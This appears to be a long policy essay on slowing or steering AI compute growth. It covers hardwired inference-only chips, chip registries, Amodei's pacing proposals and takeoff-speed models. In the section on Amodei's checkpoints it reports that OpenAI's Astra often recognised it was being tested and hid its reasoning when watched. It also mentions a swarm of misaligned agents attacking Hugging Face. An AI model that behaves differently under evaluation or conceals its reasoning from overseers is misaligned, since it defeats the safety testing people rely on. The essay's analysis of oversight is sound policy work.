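Open models give advocates of a production halt another reason to prefer it to rules about training. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that safety work at the leading laboratories gains between a few months and a couple of years before open models reach the same capability. After that, even perfect safeguards at those laboratories would not be enough, because anyone can download an open model. The developers of open models need chips too, so a production halt would affect them whether or not they had agreed to any safeguards, though it would not recall models they had already released.

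New chips are also easier to control than old ones, because so few companies can make them. *AI Breakout Time* adds that $400 million transactions are much easier to trace than $40,000 ones, and that anyone trying to build their own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines would first need cutting-edge optics and lasers. Barnett notes that a new way to make chips without huge factories could change this. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that governments could stop AI chip production while factories kept making chips for phones and other products.

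The most detailed plan of this kind appeared in October 2026, when Krueger, the statistician William Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and more than twenty others published a working paper on a "hardwired" pause of about ten years. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, but only if each can verify that the other is pausing too. Fithian and Holliday explained the plan to Nautilus.

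Once they agree, chipmakers stop producing chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Governments enforce this by controlling lithography machines and rare earths as well as the chips. Inference doesn't change a model's internal numbers, so an inference-only chip could restrict the operations that training uses to change them and specialise in the rest. Chipmakers could also design it to run only models that had passed safety tests.

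Until the new chips arrived, governments would register the existing ones, check that their owners were not using them for training, and phase them out as replacements became available. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen, adds that scientists might keep some training-capable chips in internationally governed "preserves", where they could use them for declared, transparent research.

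The economic case is that companies could keep selling access to existing models during a pause. A pause could also make specialised chips more attractive. A company has little reason today to build a particular model into a chip if a better model will replace it within months, but during a pause the same chip might be useful for years.

Chips of this kind already exist. A Toronto company, Taalas, has etched Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model into a chip called the HC1. Taalas says the chip generates about 17,000 tokens, or pieces of text, a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, while using about 200 watts. AI Central's *Hardwired* cautions that these are the company's own figures. The model has 8 billion internal numbers, so one with a trillion would need about 125 such chips at the same density. The HC1's owner can't retrain the model on the chip but could load adjustments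 made elsewhere, because the chip also has rewritable memory for adapters, small additions that change how the model behaves.

The HC1 needs neither the fast memory that AI companies are short of nor advanced packaging. That would make inference-only chips easier to produce in quantity, but it would also remove two of the bottlenecks that governments could use to control them. Losing those bottlenecks matters less if the chip can run only one approved model, unless that model later turns out to be dangerous. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google have procedures for suspending customers or retiring models on their platforms, which *Beyond Training* (2026) describes as partial versions of an off-switch. Those procedures would not work on a chip that someone runs at home.

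Research designs suggest that replacing the model in the next batch of such chips might at least be cheap. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a chip that stores the model in metal wires in its upper layers. Chips with different versions of the model would share the most expensive photomasks (the stencils factories use to print circuits), and the method would cut the mask cost of an updated model by about 92%. Inspectors would then have to check both how many chips a factory made and which model it built into them.

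Less specialised inference chips would be easier to supply but also easier to misuse for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inference-only manufacturing as moderately feasible and one to four years away. It warns that owners could probably use some current inference chips for training with little effort, as someone has already done with Amazon's Inferentia. Future chips would have to be particularly bad at training, for example because they perform operations in a fixed order, and remain so despite determined attempts to get round the restriction.

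If replacements took four years, governments would have to either let factories keep making training-capable chips, adding to the stock they wanted to eliminate, or accept a fixed supply of compute while demand grew. Existing chips could do inference in the meantime, and more of them would be free for it once training stopped. But a shortage would give companies a strong reason to lobby for an exemption.

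Inference-only chips would not stop AI from becoming more capable either. Their owners could run more copies of approved models, let each copy work for longer and give it better tools. Holliday is probably right that models couldn't recursively improve themselves by training successors on such chips. But the models might still think of better training algorithms, which somebody with hidden hardware could use.

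### The chips that already exist

The hardwired pause therefore depends on finding most of the old chips. Krueger, citing the working paper's analysis, writes that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of them. Fithian explains that they would do this using records. AI chips are expensive, so manufacturers and sellers document them, and a business that buys $10 million of computer equipment would lose a large tax saving if it didn't report the purchase.

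Those records should be enough to identify most commercial owners. They are less useful against a government that buys chips for its own military, or a smuggler who sells through shell companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expected roughly a million chips to remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. If 99.9% is right, about 20,000 of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts would remain unaccounted for. Governments could demand records that independent researchers cannot see, which may explain some of this fifty-fold difference.

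The difference affects how long a pause could safely last. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. An evader with 20,000 similar chips would need at least 20 to 30 months to do the same computation. An evader with a million could do it in about two weeks, though nobody is likely to gather that many in secret. But if a million chips were missing, several groups could each hide 100,000.

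Fithian compares evading a pause to stealing the Louvre's entire Renaissance collection rather than just the Mona Lisa. He adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. This is reassuring at the start of a pause, when going beyond Astra would take even more chips than Astra did, but less so as algorithms improve. The table shows how many chips a run that now needs 100,000 would need later, if it lasted just as long.

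| Yearly improvement in algorithms | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 44,000 | 13,000 | 1,700 |
| 3× | 11,000 | 410 | 2 |

Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because there would be fewer chips for experiments and less money to be made from new models. The last figure is also an extrapolation that nobody should take literally. But at either rate, 20,000 hidden chips would be enough for an Astra-sized run within five years. The Mint article accepts that more efficient training would make defection easier to hide, and says that the length of the pause depends partly on how fast efficiency improves. The phase-out matters because registering 99.9% of the old chips protects the pause only at first. After several years, governments would need to have retired most of the registered chips, and as few hidden ones as possible should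 still be working.

The article lists other problems. A pause may fail without a sufficiently complete census of chips, governments would have to monitor chip factories strictly, and leaders in Washington and Beijing may lack the patience to keep cooperating. The owners of approved models could become monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. Fithian also says that the tools for checking how people use existing chips are unfinished and will probably take some time to become reliable.

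Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, cautions against putting most technical and political effort into proving that chips run only permitted models. She is discussing inspection methods, such as repeating a sample of a chip's calculations, and does not want people to abandon them. The alternative is to check that training stays within agreed limits, which is probably harder technically but would allow some training to continue. The choice matters to the hardwired pause because once most training-capable chips have been replaced, the world can't easily switch to limited, supervised training if researchers decide they need it.

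The Washington Free Beacon is more hostile to treaties in general. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when governments ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and four more have acquired them since. It credits American protection of allies, more than the treaty, with keeping the number down. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday instead think nuclear history suggests that an agreement is worth trying. Four new nuclear states in more than fifty years is a respectable record if each new one adds some risk, but a poor one if a single violation is enough for disaster, as it might be with superintelligence. However, the AI supply chain passes through a few companies, and a pause would not need to last fifty years to be useful.

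### What each policy leaves behind

The three policies differ most in what they would let developers do once the restrictions ended.

| Policy | Training | Installed compute | Chip improvement | Resources ready for use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium | Continues at existing sites | Grows more slowly | Continues, perhaps with less money | Stored chips and better chip designs |
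| Compute cap on training | Limited | Can keep growing | Continues | Chips that were serving customers |
| Hardwired pause | Largely stops as governments register and phase out old chips | Inference compute grows while training-capable compute shrinks | Continues for inference chips | Factories that could return to making training-capable chips |

A moratorium on construction gives the weakest protection against catastrophic AI because it allows bigger training runs on existing compute. A cap limits training directly but leaves the most compute available for a later surge. MIRI's agreement would let inspectors track that compute as it accumulates, which would help them notice a breach, but the chips would still be available when the agreement ends.

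Growth in installed compute can also undermine an agreement before anyone decides to end it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two rival countries that pause at different levels of capability. When the pause begins, the follower is six months behind and would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stayed halted. If compute keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats can advance faster, so its rival has less time to detect the breach and respond. The countries then have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than they gain from cooperating.

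In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 after two years of a pause. Cooperation stops being worthwhile when the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation worthwhile for 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. If both countries make verified commitments to safety research, cooperation remains worthwhile for 25.5 months. The inputs are illustrative, including the assumption that compute doubles every six months. Epoch AI estimates that compute from newly sold chips doubles every nine months, which would make the catch-up time fall more slowly.

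A hardwired pause addresses this problem better than a cap does, because the chips that a cheating country could use for training would become scarcer over time. But if algorithms improved faster than governments retired the old chips, a secret project would still take less time each year.

The pause would also leave less hardware for an immediate surge afterwards. Chips with one model built in could not run its successor, and chips that lacked training operations could run a new model but not train it. Developers would have to wait for factories to switch to training-capable chips and refill the data centres. That might not take long, since the factories would have spent the pause producing advanced AI chips, and OpenAI took its Jalapeño inference chip from design to production in nine months. Governments that wanted a gradual restart would therefore have to keep limiting the output of training-capable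 chips after the pause.

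## For steering compute without changing its speed

Some advocates would leave the growth rate of hardware alone and instead try to influence who gets compute, what its owners may use it for, and what developers must show before they use it. They doubt that advocates can change the growth rate much, and they are unsure whether faster or slower growth would be better.

### How far advocates could move the growth rate

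Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026. One way to compare a campaign with spending on that scale is to convert its effect into days of growth. If installed compute grows by a factor of g each year, a one-off change that leaves x times as much compute as there would have been moves later milestones by

days = 365 × ln x ÷ ln g

A positive answer means sooner and a negative one later. Compute has recently grown roughly 2.5× a year, or about 0.25% a day, so a 1% change equals about four days of growth. If nobody retires chips, those added in the past year make up 60% of the total, so cutting a year's new chips by 10% cuts the total by 6%. The cases below are invented.

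| Change | Effect on installed compute | Shift in later milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates bring about $1 billion of extra investment | +0.08% | 8 hours sooner |
| Campaigns block 10% of a year's new compute | −6% | 25 days later |
| The same, but companies install three-quarters of it elsewhere | −1.5% | 6 days later |
| Growth falls from 2.5× to 2.4× a year for three years | −12% by the end | 7 weeks later |

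Even eight hours is an overestimate, because it assumes the whole $1 billion buys working chips. In late 2026, much of the money would raise the price of memory instead. The companies also lobby for their own permits and tax relief, so an advocate who joins them adds little.

Blocking compute probably achieves more than adding it for the same effort. A data centre needs chips, power and a permit, so withholding any one of them stops the project, while supplying more of one helps only if it is the one in short supply. The state moratoria show that local politics can slow building. But companies can move their chips, and stopping 10% of the world's new compute would take an enormous campaign. Better algorithms would also shorten the delay. If they improve 3× a year, developers make up for a 6% loss of compute in 11 days, instead of the 25 it would take without those improvements.

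The leverage argument is therefore much stronger against pushing for growth than against obstructing it. Decisions about how to use compute can matter as much as either. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The delay affected only one company, and it is hard to say how much credit outside advocates deserve. But a few executives could make the decision without halting any data center construction.

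### Uncertainty about the direction

Suppose an advocate thinks there is a 60% chance that faster hardware growth reduces the risk of catastrophe and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. On average, a successful push then reduces risk by only a fifth as much as it would if faster growth were certain to help, since 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The worked example of takeoff gives some reason for this doubt, because extra spending lengthened takeoff under some assumptions and shortened it under others.

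An advocate in that position might prefer measures that help either way. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, take this approach to AI policy generally in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They were responding to an open letter in which AI company employees asked governments to pace frontier development. They find evidence for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it less clear how much that would accelerate AI's capabilities.

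Uncertainty does not make the present growth rate a neutral choice, though. If Gloor is right that slowing down too late is harder to recover from than slowing down too early, a 40% chance of harm may be enough reason to oppose growth. For someone who is 90% sure that slower is better, doubt reduces the expected benefit of slowing down by only a fifth, so the argument should hardly change their view.

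### Amodei's pacing proposals

The idea of tying progress to evidence of safety predates the current campaign. Carnegie Endowment (2024) published a primer on "if-then commitments", under which a developer whose model has a certain dangerous capability must have certain protections in place or delay. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways for developers to pause when a model fails a test, ranging from a voluntary pause under public pressure to a legally required one.

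In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called for something similar across the industry, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. AI had begun to help build its successors, and the July attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He thought that slowing down by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if companies used the time well (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

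He proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with rivals such as China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could publish without Anthropic's approval, and the company could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked. The second step, coordination between competitors, would need an antitrust exemption.

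Amodei also suggested checkpoints at defined levels of capability, where a developer would have to show that a model had specific safety properties before advancing it further or releasing it to customers. According to NDTV Profit, he also considered limits on training compute, but thought developers might get round them more easily than tests of behaviour. That is plausible, given how fast algorithms improve. But tests of behaviour are also getting less reliable. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra recognised that it was being tested about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

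The September essay set no timetable, compute limit or common measure of how much each company should slow down, as Diario TI's *Dario Amodei advierte sobre los riesgos de la IA* points out. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offered five principles for legislation. The details below come from summaries by The Business Times, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

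| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release |
| Testing and auditing | Agencies or licensed outsiders test for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government can block training, internal use or release |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work in each company with access like an employee's |
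| Speed limit | Developers wait 60–90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors |
| Pacing | Developers meet safety thresholds before advancing further |

None of these measures limits how many chips a company may buy. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit, with an exemption for safety research. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that the company has also moved staff into alignment and security and plans to move another 100.

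The AI Futures Project thinks most pacing rules are imperfect proxies for risk. It would prefer a law that caps risk directly and relies on outside assessors to enforce the cap. Its example is an existential risk below 1% a month, which would allow up to 11% a year. It accepts that such a law would take longer to prepare and that governments might carry it out badly. Nobody can yet measure existential risk to within a percentage point, so assessors would have to rely on judgement, which companies would dispute.

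### Compute for safety research, and chips that report their use

Another proposal would reserve some compute for safety research. If every developer set aside 20% of its compute, compute for other work would reach any given level about three months later than it otherwise would, assuming growth of 2.5× a year. After that one-time delay, compute for safety and compute for other work would both grow at the original rate.

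The wording of such a promise matters because a fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share as the total grows. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to use over four years. If OpenAI's total then grew 2.5× a year, the promised amount would have been 1.3% of the total three years later. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. A useful rule would have to reserve a share of current compute and let outsiders check how the developer uses it. The outsiders would also need to decide what counts as safety research, since work that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable.

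Such a reserve would matter more if AI systems did much of the safety research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that any policy meant to buy time for automated alignment research must leave enough compute to run it and allow access to sufficiently capable models. This does not establish how much extra compute would help safety research.

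Governments could also require chips with built-in controls. Besides location reporting, Carlsmith lists several controls from Anthony Aguirre's work, such as making chips connect only to approved chips, limit their own speed or produce trustworthy records of a training run. Restricting connections would let a company run models on small groups of chips while making it hard to join thousands of them for training. One of the three chip bills that Amodei supports would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, according to The Business Times.

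The bills would also restrict who gets the chips, mainly by tightening export controls. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that Amodei combines holding back China's AI development with making a deal with it. If the United States slowed down and China did not, the danger might come from Chinese models instead. But the controls make it harder to persuade Beijing to accept a deal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

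### Carlsmith's case for being able to restrain AI

Carlsmith starts by noting that safety research takes time. If developers need longer to make the next generation of AI safe than competition allows, they will fail unless something slows them down. Some people admit this could happen but still reject restraint, and Carlsmith thinks their plan for that case amounts to letting humanity die. He wants governments and companies to "build the brakes" so that they can slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears.

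Carlsmith also disputes the assumption that rivals will always race. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to superintelligence and gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, you have good reason to rush too. If it holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk. If extinction is worth 0 and a future led by your country is worth 1, rushing is worth 0.5, so holding back is better as long as you value a future shared with the rival at more than about 0.56. Neither country then wants to rush first, but each can make a race more likely by assuming that the other will. Carlsmith admits that this argument fails if a government doesn't believe in the danger.

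He thinks restraint within one country could work much like aviation safety. A company would submit its case for the next step to a neutral regulator, which would approve or reject it without building any AI itself. This is much harder between rival countries, because an international inspector might pass one country's secrets to another, which could help hidden projects catch up. Better algorithms would help those projects too, so he expects restraint based mainly on compute to last a few years, perhaps somewhat longer, but not decades.

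Carlsmith acknowledges that international restraint could put AI under the control of one dominant country or project, the drawback that worries him most. It could also let authoritarian states catch up, leave the world exposed to other dangers for longer, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. He criticises advocates who favour a pause even if the risk is 1% or less, or who would lift it only after something close to proof of safety. He thinks these drawbacks could outweigh the benefits of a particular restraint even while AI is still quite dangerous.

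His argument supports steering because governments can prepare to restrain AI while chip production continues. It is a weaker argument for neutrality about compute growth. If restraint may become necessary, advocates should care about anything that makes it harder, including new manufacturers and untracked chips.

### Promises, investors and unused capacity

Critics of pacing doubt that companies will keep their promises when keeping them is expensive. Rodriguez notes that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers could not establish whether it was safe. Infobae observes that in September Anthropic had promised only to let people watch the company, which is different from slowing it down.

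In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the embedded evaluators but finds that companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also expects that a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law without revealing much.

Amodei wants legislation because he accepts that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. He would let states go further than federal law and keep companies liable for harm even when they comply with federal law. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on risk oversight and independent evaluation, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Legislation addresses the objection that promises are easy to drop, but not Mowshowitz's worry, since a legal duty to write reports is of little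 use if regulators can't tell good reports from bad ones.

Companies that build more compute also face pressure to use it. A $10 billion cluster that loses its value evenly over five years loses about $5.5 million a day, or $230 million over a six-week delay. Companies that borrowed to build will find such delays hard to explain to lenders. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic and xAI were raising money to expand while their leaders endorsed pacing. Advocates of steering can reply that chips kept out of training could still serve customers, so the owner would lose much less than this.

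That makes restraint easier but, as with a compute cap, leaves an overhang. Over the two years Amodei hopes to gain, growth of 2.5× a year would increase installed compute more than sixfold. Carlsmith's answer is to require each new level of capability to pass its own checkpoint, rather than pause once and then resume the race, so developers could not use all the extra compute at once. This works as long as governments enforce the checkpoints, but if a new government abolishes them, that limit would disappear.

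### What advocates could lose

Advocates who pushed for faster hardware growth would have to explain why their safety policy was also what chipmakers and AI companies wanted. They would probably lose the support of campaigners against data centres, and perhaps the trust of people who had heard them warn about catastrophe.

Opposing growth has different drawbacks. Alberto reports that President Trump has rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", so advocates who campaign against data centres may lose access to his administration. They may also lose the cooperation of companies whose models they want to inspect. In return they gain a large popular movement, though it may be temporary.

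Amodei's plan has drawn criticism from several directions, even though steering might seem to avoid both problems. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a cold reception outside Anthropic. Hot Air calls the plan self-serving and argues that the evaluators would come from organisations tied to Anthropic and its backers. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) takes a milder view of Amodei's motives but objects to giving such influence to the head of the company winning the race. On the left, Representative Greg Casar, who co-sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence, thinks slowing down is not enough, according to Common Dreams.

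Much of this criticism concerns Amodei's role as head of an AI company more than his policies. Advocates with no stake in an AI company could propose the same checkpoints and face less suspicion, especially if the government chose and paid the evaluators. They would still have to say in advance what evidence would make them ask for more than steering. Otherwise, campaigners for a moratorium could reasonably accuse them of giving the companies an excuse to keep building.

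## Does more hardware make takeoff faster or slower?

The earlier worked example of takeoff left out AI's contribution to AI research. With that contribution, developers need chips both to train models and to run the AI systems that do research. In most takeoff models that include this feedback, a lasting increase in hardware shortens takeoff. The effect of spending money sooner is less clear, because it depends on how much developers can still raise their spending when takeoff begins.

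### Davidson's compute-centric framework

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that modelled takeoff by tracking the growth of effective compute. In his framework, an AI's abilities depend on how much effective compute was used to train it. Takeoff starts when AI could readily do 20% of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and ends when AI could do all of them as well as a human professional.

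Davidson's best guess was that the AI at the end of takeoff would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the AI at the start, but his estimates ranged from tenfold to a billionfold. The evidence for the best guess is thin. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and tripling the size of a model takes about ten times the training compute. If a chimpanzee could not do a fifth of human cognitive work, the increase might be only tenfold. But machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700 without coming close to doing everything, so AI might be able to do 20% of cognitive work long before it can do the rest.

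In Davidson's framework, AI progress speeds itself up in two ways. Impressive results attract money, which pays for larger training runs and more research on chips and algorithms. AI systems also do part of that research. Davidson thought that by the time AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, it would probably be speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. In his simulations, automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. Assuming AGI arrives this century, he gave a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year and a 50% chance that it would last less than three.

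One of Davidson's rough calculations shows why progress could be so fast near the end. He assumed that 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI algorithms every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 years of work. He also assumed that the easier discoveries would have run out by the time of AGI, and that a doubling would then take 4 million years of work. If developers trained the AGI with 10^32 operations over four months, a tenth of the same chips could then run about 100 million copies, each as productive as a human researcher, and twice as many chips could run twice as many copies. The 100 million copies would do 4 million years of work in about two weeks, though Davidson put it at a month.

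Davidson assumed that AGI would take about 10^36 operations to train with the algorithms of 2020. If it takes only about 10^31, he estimated a 40% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year. An AGI that needs less compute arrives sooner, when the largest training runs still use a small part of the world's chips, so developers can quickly enlarge those runs by using more of the existing chips. Short timelines therefore tend to go with fast takeoff in this framework, the opposite of what Altman hoped for in 2023. But this compares worlds where AGI is easy to build with worlds where it is hard, so it doesn't show what happens if developers hurry.

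To roughly estimate how long the 10,000-fold increase in effective compute would take, suppose that the largest training run uses 1% of the world's AI chips when takeoff starts, and that one developer could use all of them by the end. Taking over more chips would then supply a 100-fold increase, and better algorithms and chips would have to supply another 100-fold. If algorithms improve 3× a year and chips 1.49×, that takes 3.1 years. If the largest run uses 10% of the chips at the start, better algorithms and chips have to supply a 1,000-fold increase, which takes 4.6 years. If chips improve 2× a year instead, the two times fall to 2.6 and 3.9 years.

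As in the earlier example, higher spending at the start lengthens takeoff and faster chip improvement shortens it. But these figures leave out automation, and a developer that already uses 10% of the world's chips can run more AI researchers from the first day.

### How early investment could backfire

Maxime Riché used to think that investing early might soften takeoff, but changed his mind after building the simple model he describes in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*. He adds up the logarithms of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and assumes that takeoff starts when the total reaches a fixed level. With more investment, takeoff starts at a lower level of software efficiency, so more software improvements are still to be made. AI researchers can make those much faster than anyone can build chips.

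A developer that does a larger training run also has more chips to run the finished model on. In Riché's model, 100 times the investment buys a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data, and the training chips can then run ten times as many copies. Because copies of the same model partly duplicate one another's work, he assumes that ten times as many copies do only about 3.2 times as much research.

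Riché compared a baseline with a case in which developers use up their room for further investment three times as fast before takeoff. The maximum speed of takeoff rose from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. When he left out the extra copies, it rose only from 25.5 to 28, so the copies account for most of the effect. Riché says the numbers are illustrative, and even the baseline's growth by a factor of 10^24 in a year is hard to take literally.

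How early investment affects takeoff speed depends on whether investment would have reached its maximum by the start of takeoff anyway. If so, investing early doesn't change the speed, provided that it doesn't change the balance between hardware and software efficiency. It does give researchers more time to study more capable models. If investment would still have been rising, investing more makes takeoff faster. Gloor likewise saw no benefit from acceleration in that case.

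Riché's conclusion seems to contradict the earlier worked example, in which faster spending lengthened takeoff by about seven months. The results differ partly because they measure different things. Those seven months came at the beginning of takeoff, whereas Riché starts measuring when AI can do roughly 90% of cognitive work. He also measures takeoff's maximum speed, not its length. Early spending could therefore lengthen the first part of takeoff somewhat and still make the last part, which worries safety advocates most, more abrupt.

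The model is too rough to establish this. Riché chose several of its constants more or less arbitrarily, spent 33 hours on the post and warned that it might be wrong in important ways. He also thought he might have greatly overestimated the effect of extra copies. His reason was that techniques that make a model reason for longer, or combine many models into one agent, use chips that could otherwise run more researchers. These techniques have since become much more common.

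Riché also tried faster investment growth in Davidson's model and again found a faster takeoff. But he raised the growth rate both before and after investors realise how important AI is, so his test doesn't show whether faster early spending alone would help. A test of that would raise the growth rate only before investors realise this and leave the eventual limit unchanged.

One reader replied that Riché underestimated the benefits of increasing spending quickly because he treated the room for more investment as fixed. That room depends on the gap between the chips in the largest training run and all the chips a developer could buy. The gap grows as the industry makes more AI chips, so a developer that waits will have more chips to draw on later. This is a good argument for using chips promptly, but not for making more of them.

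### How much chip output is left to take over

AI companies have been increasing their compute faster than the chip industry has been expanding. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, explains that their hardware spending grew 3–4× a year mainly because AI took a growing share of chip production. He estimated that AI accounted for about 20% of TSMC's volume, a share that can grow at most fivefold. He calculated that if the trends continued, AI would need more than TSMC's entire output by 2027.

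Someone had argued to Greenblatt that past trends already reflected the difficulty of expanding hardware production, because it had always grown more slowly than algorithms improved. Greenblatt replied that the growing share had hidden this difficulty. Developers could postpone the slowdown for about two years by merging or buying existing hardware, which might give one of them up to ten times as much compute. But by about 2030, either spending on hardware must grow more slowly or TSMC must expand much faster than it has before.

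If takeoff starts before then, developers can draw on the remaining share and use it up within a few years. If it starts afterwards, compute can grow only as fast as factories expand and chips improve, so takeoff is slower unless software makes up the difference. New factories allow faster growth, but they may come too late to matter. Greenblatt thought a tenfold expansion would require AI to be worth well over $1 trillion a year to the economy, and he doubted this would happen long before AI became capable of taking over. The memory shortage of 2026 makes a quick expansion even less likely.

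### Whether software can accelerate on its own

The effect of extra chips also depends on what AI researchers could achieve without them. A software intelligence explosion would need no new hardware. The main objection to its possibility is that researchers have to test their ideas, and the experiments take compute. Economists often describe this kind of dependence with the production function

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

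Here Y is the speed of research, K is compute and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight α determines how much each input counts, and ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, unlimited labour cannot make up for a lack of compute. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches α^(1/ρ) × K.

With α = 0.5 and K fixed at 1, research can speed up at most 2× if ρ = −1 and 32× if ρ = −0.2. Doubling K doubles these limits to 4× and 64×. The table shows how close the speedup would get to each limit with large but finite amounts of labour.

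| ρ | Speed with 1,000× the labour | Speed with 1,000,000× the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 4.9× | 5.6× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 10× | 24× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 18× | 109× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 32× | 1,000× | None |

Extra compute speeds up research more when labour is plentiful. If compute (K) and labour (L) both start at 1, doubling compute speeds up research by 33% when ρ = −1 and by 40% when ρ = −0.2. With unlimited labour, it speeds up research by 100% for either value of ρ. More chips would therefore help AI research most during takeoff, when AI systems supply most of the labour. Because those systems run on chips, a general increase in hardware could double both inputs. That would double Y for any ρ, though duplicated work would reduce the gain.

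If compute limits a software intelligence explosion, more hardware should shorten takeoff. If it doesn't, takeoff should be fast even on existing chips, and the amount of hardware matters less. Neither case gives much support to the idea that a lasting increase in chips makes takeoff slower.

### Arguments about the compute bottleneck

Epoch AI once illustrated the objection with an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make it only about six times as fast. Estimates from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2× and 100×.

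In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, explains why he doubts such estimates. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas labour could grow many thousandfold during an intelligence explosion. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every employee were as good as the best.

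Firms can also reorganise when one input becomes plentiful, which is why economists tend to find values of ρ closer to zero over longer periods. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. They could stop failing experiments early, learn more from small ones or look for improvements that need few experiments. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10× implausible and one below 30× rather implausible, so he thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

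Davidson's most disputed argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and that better algorithms don't increase this number because developers also use them to make the largest runs more ambitious. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The number of such experiments that the world could run must therefore have fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms kept improving. But the findings of Gundlach and colleagues weaken this answer, because they suggest that many improvements brought gains only as training runs grew. If so, the growth in training runs may have kept algorithms improving even while a shortage of experiments held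 progress back.

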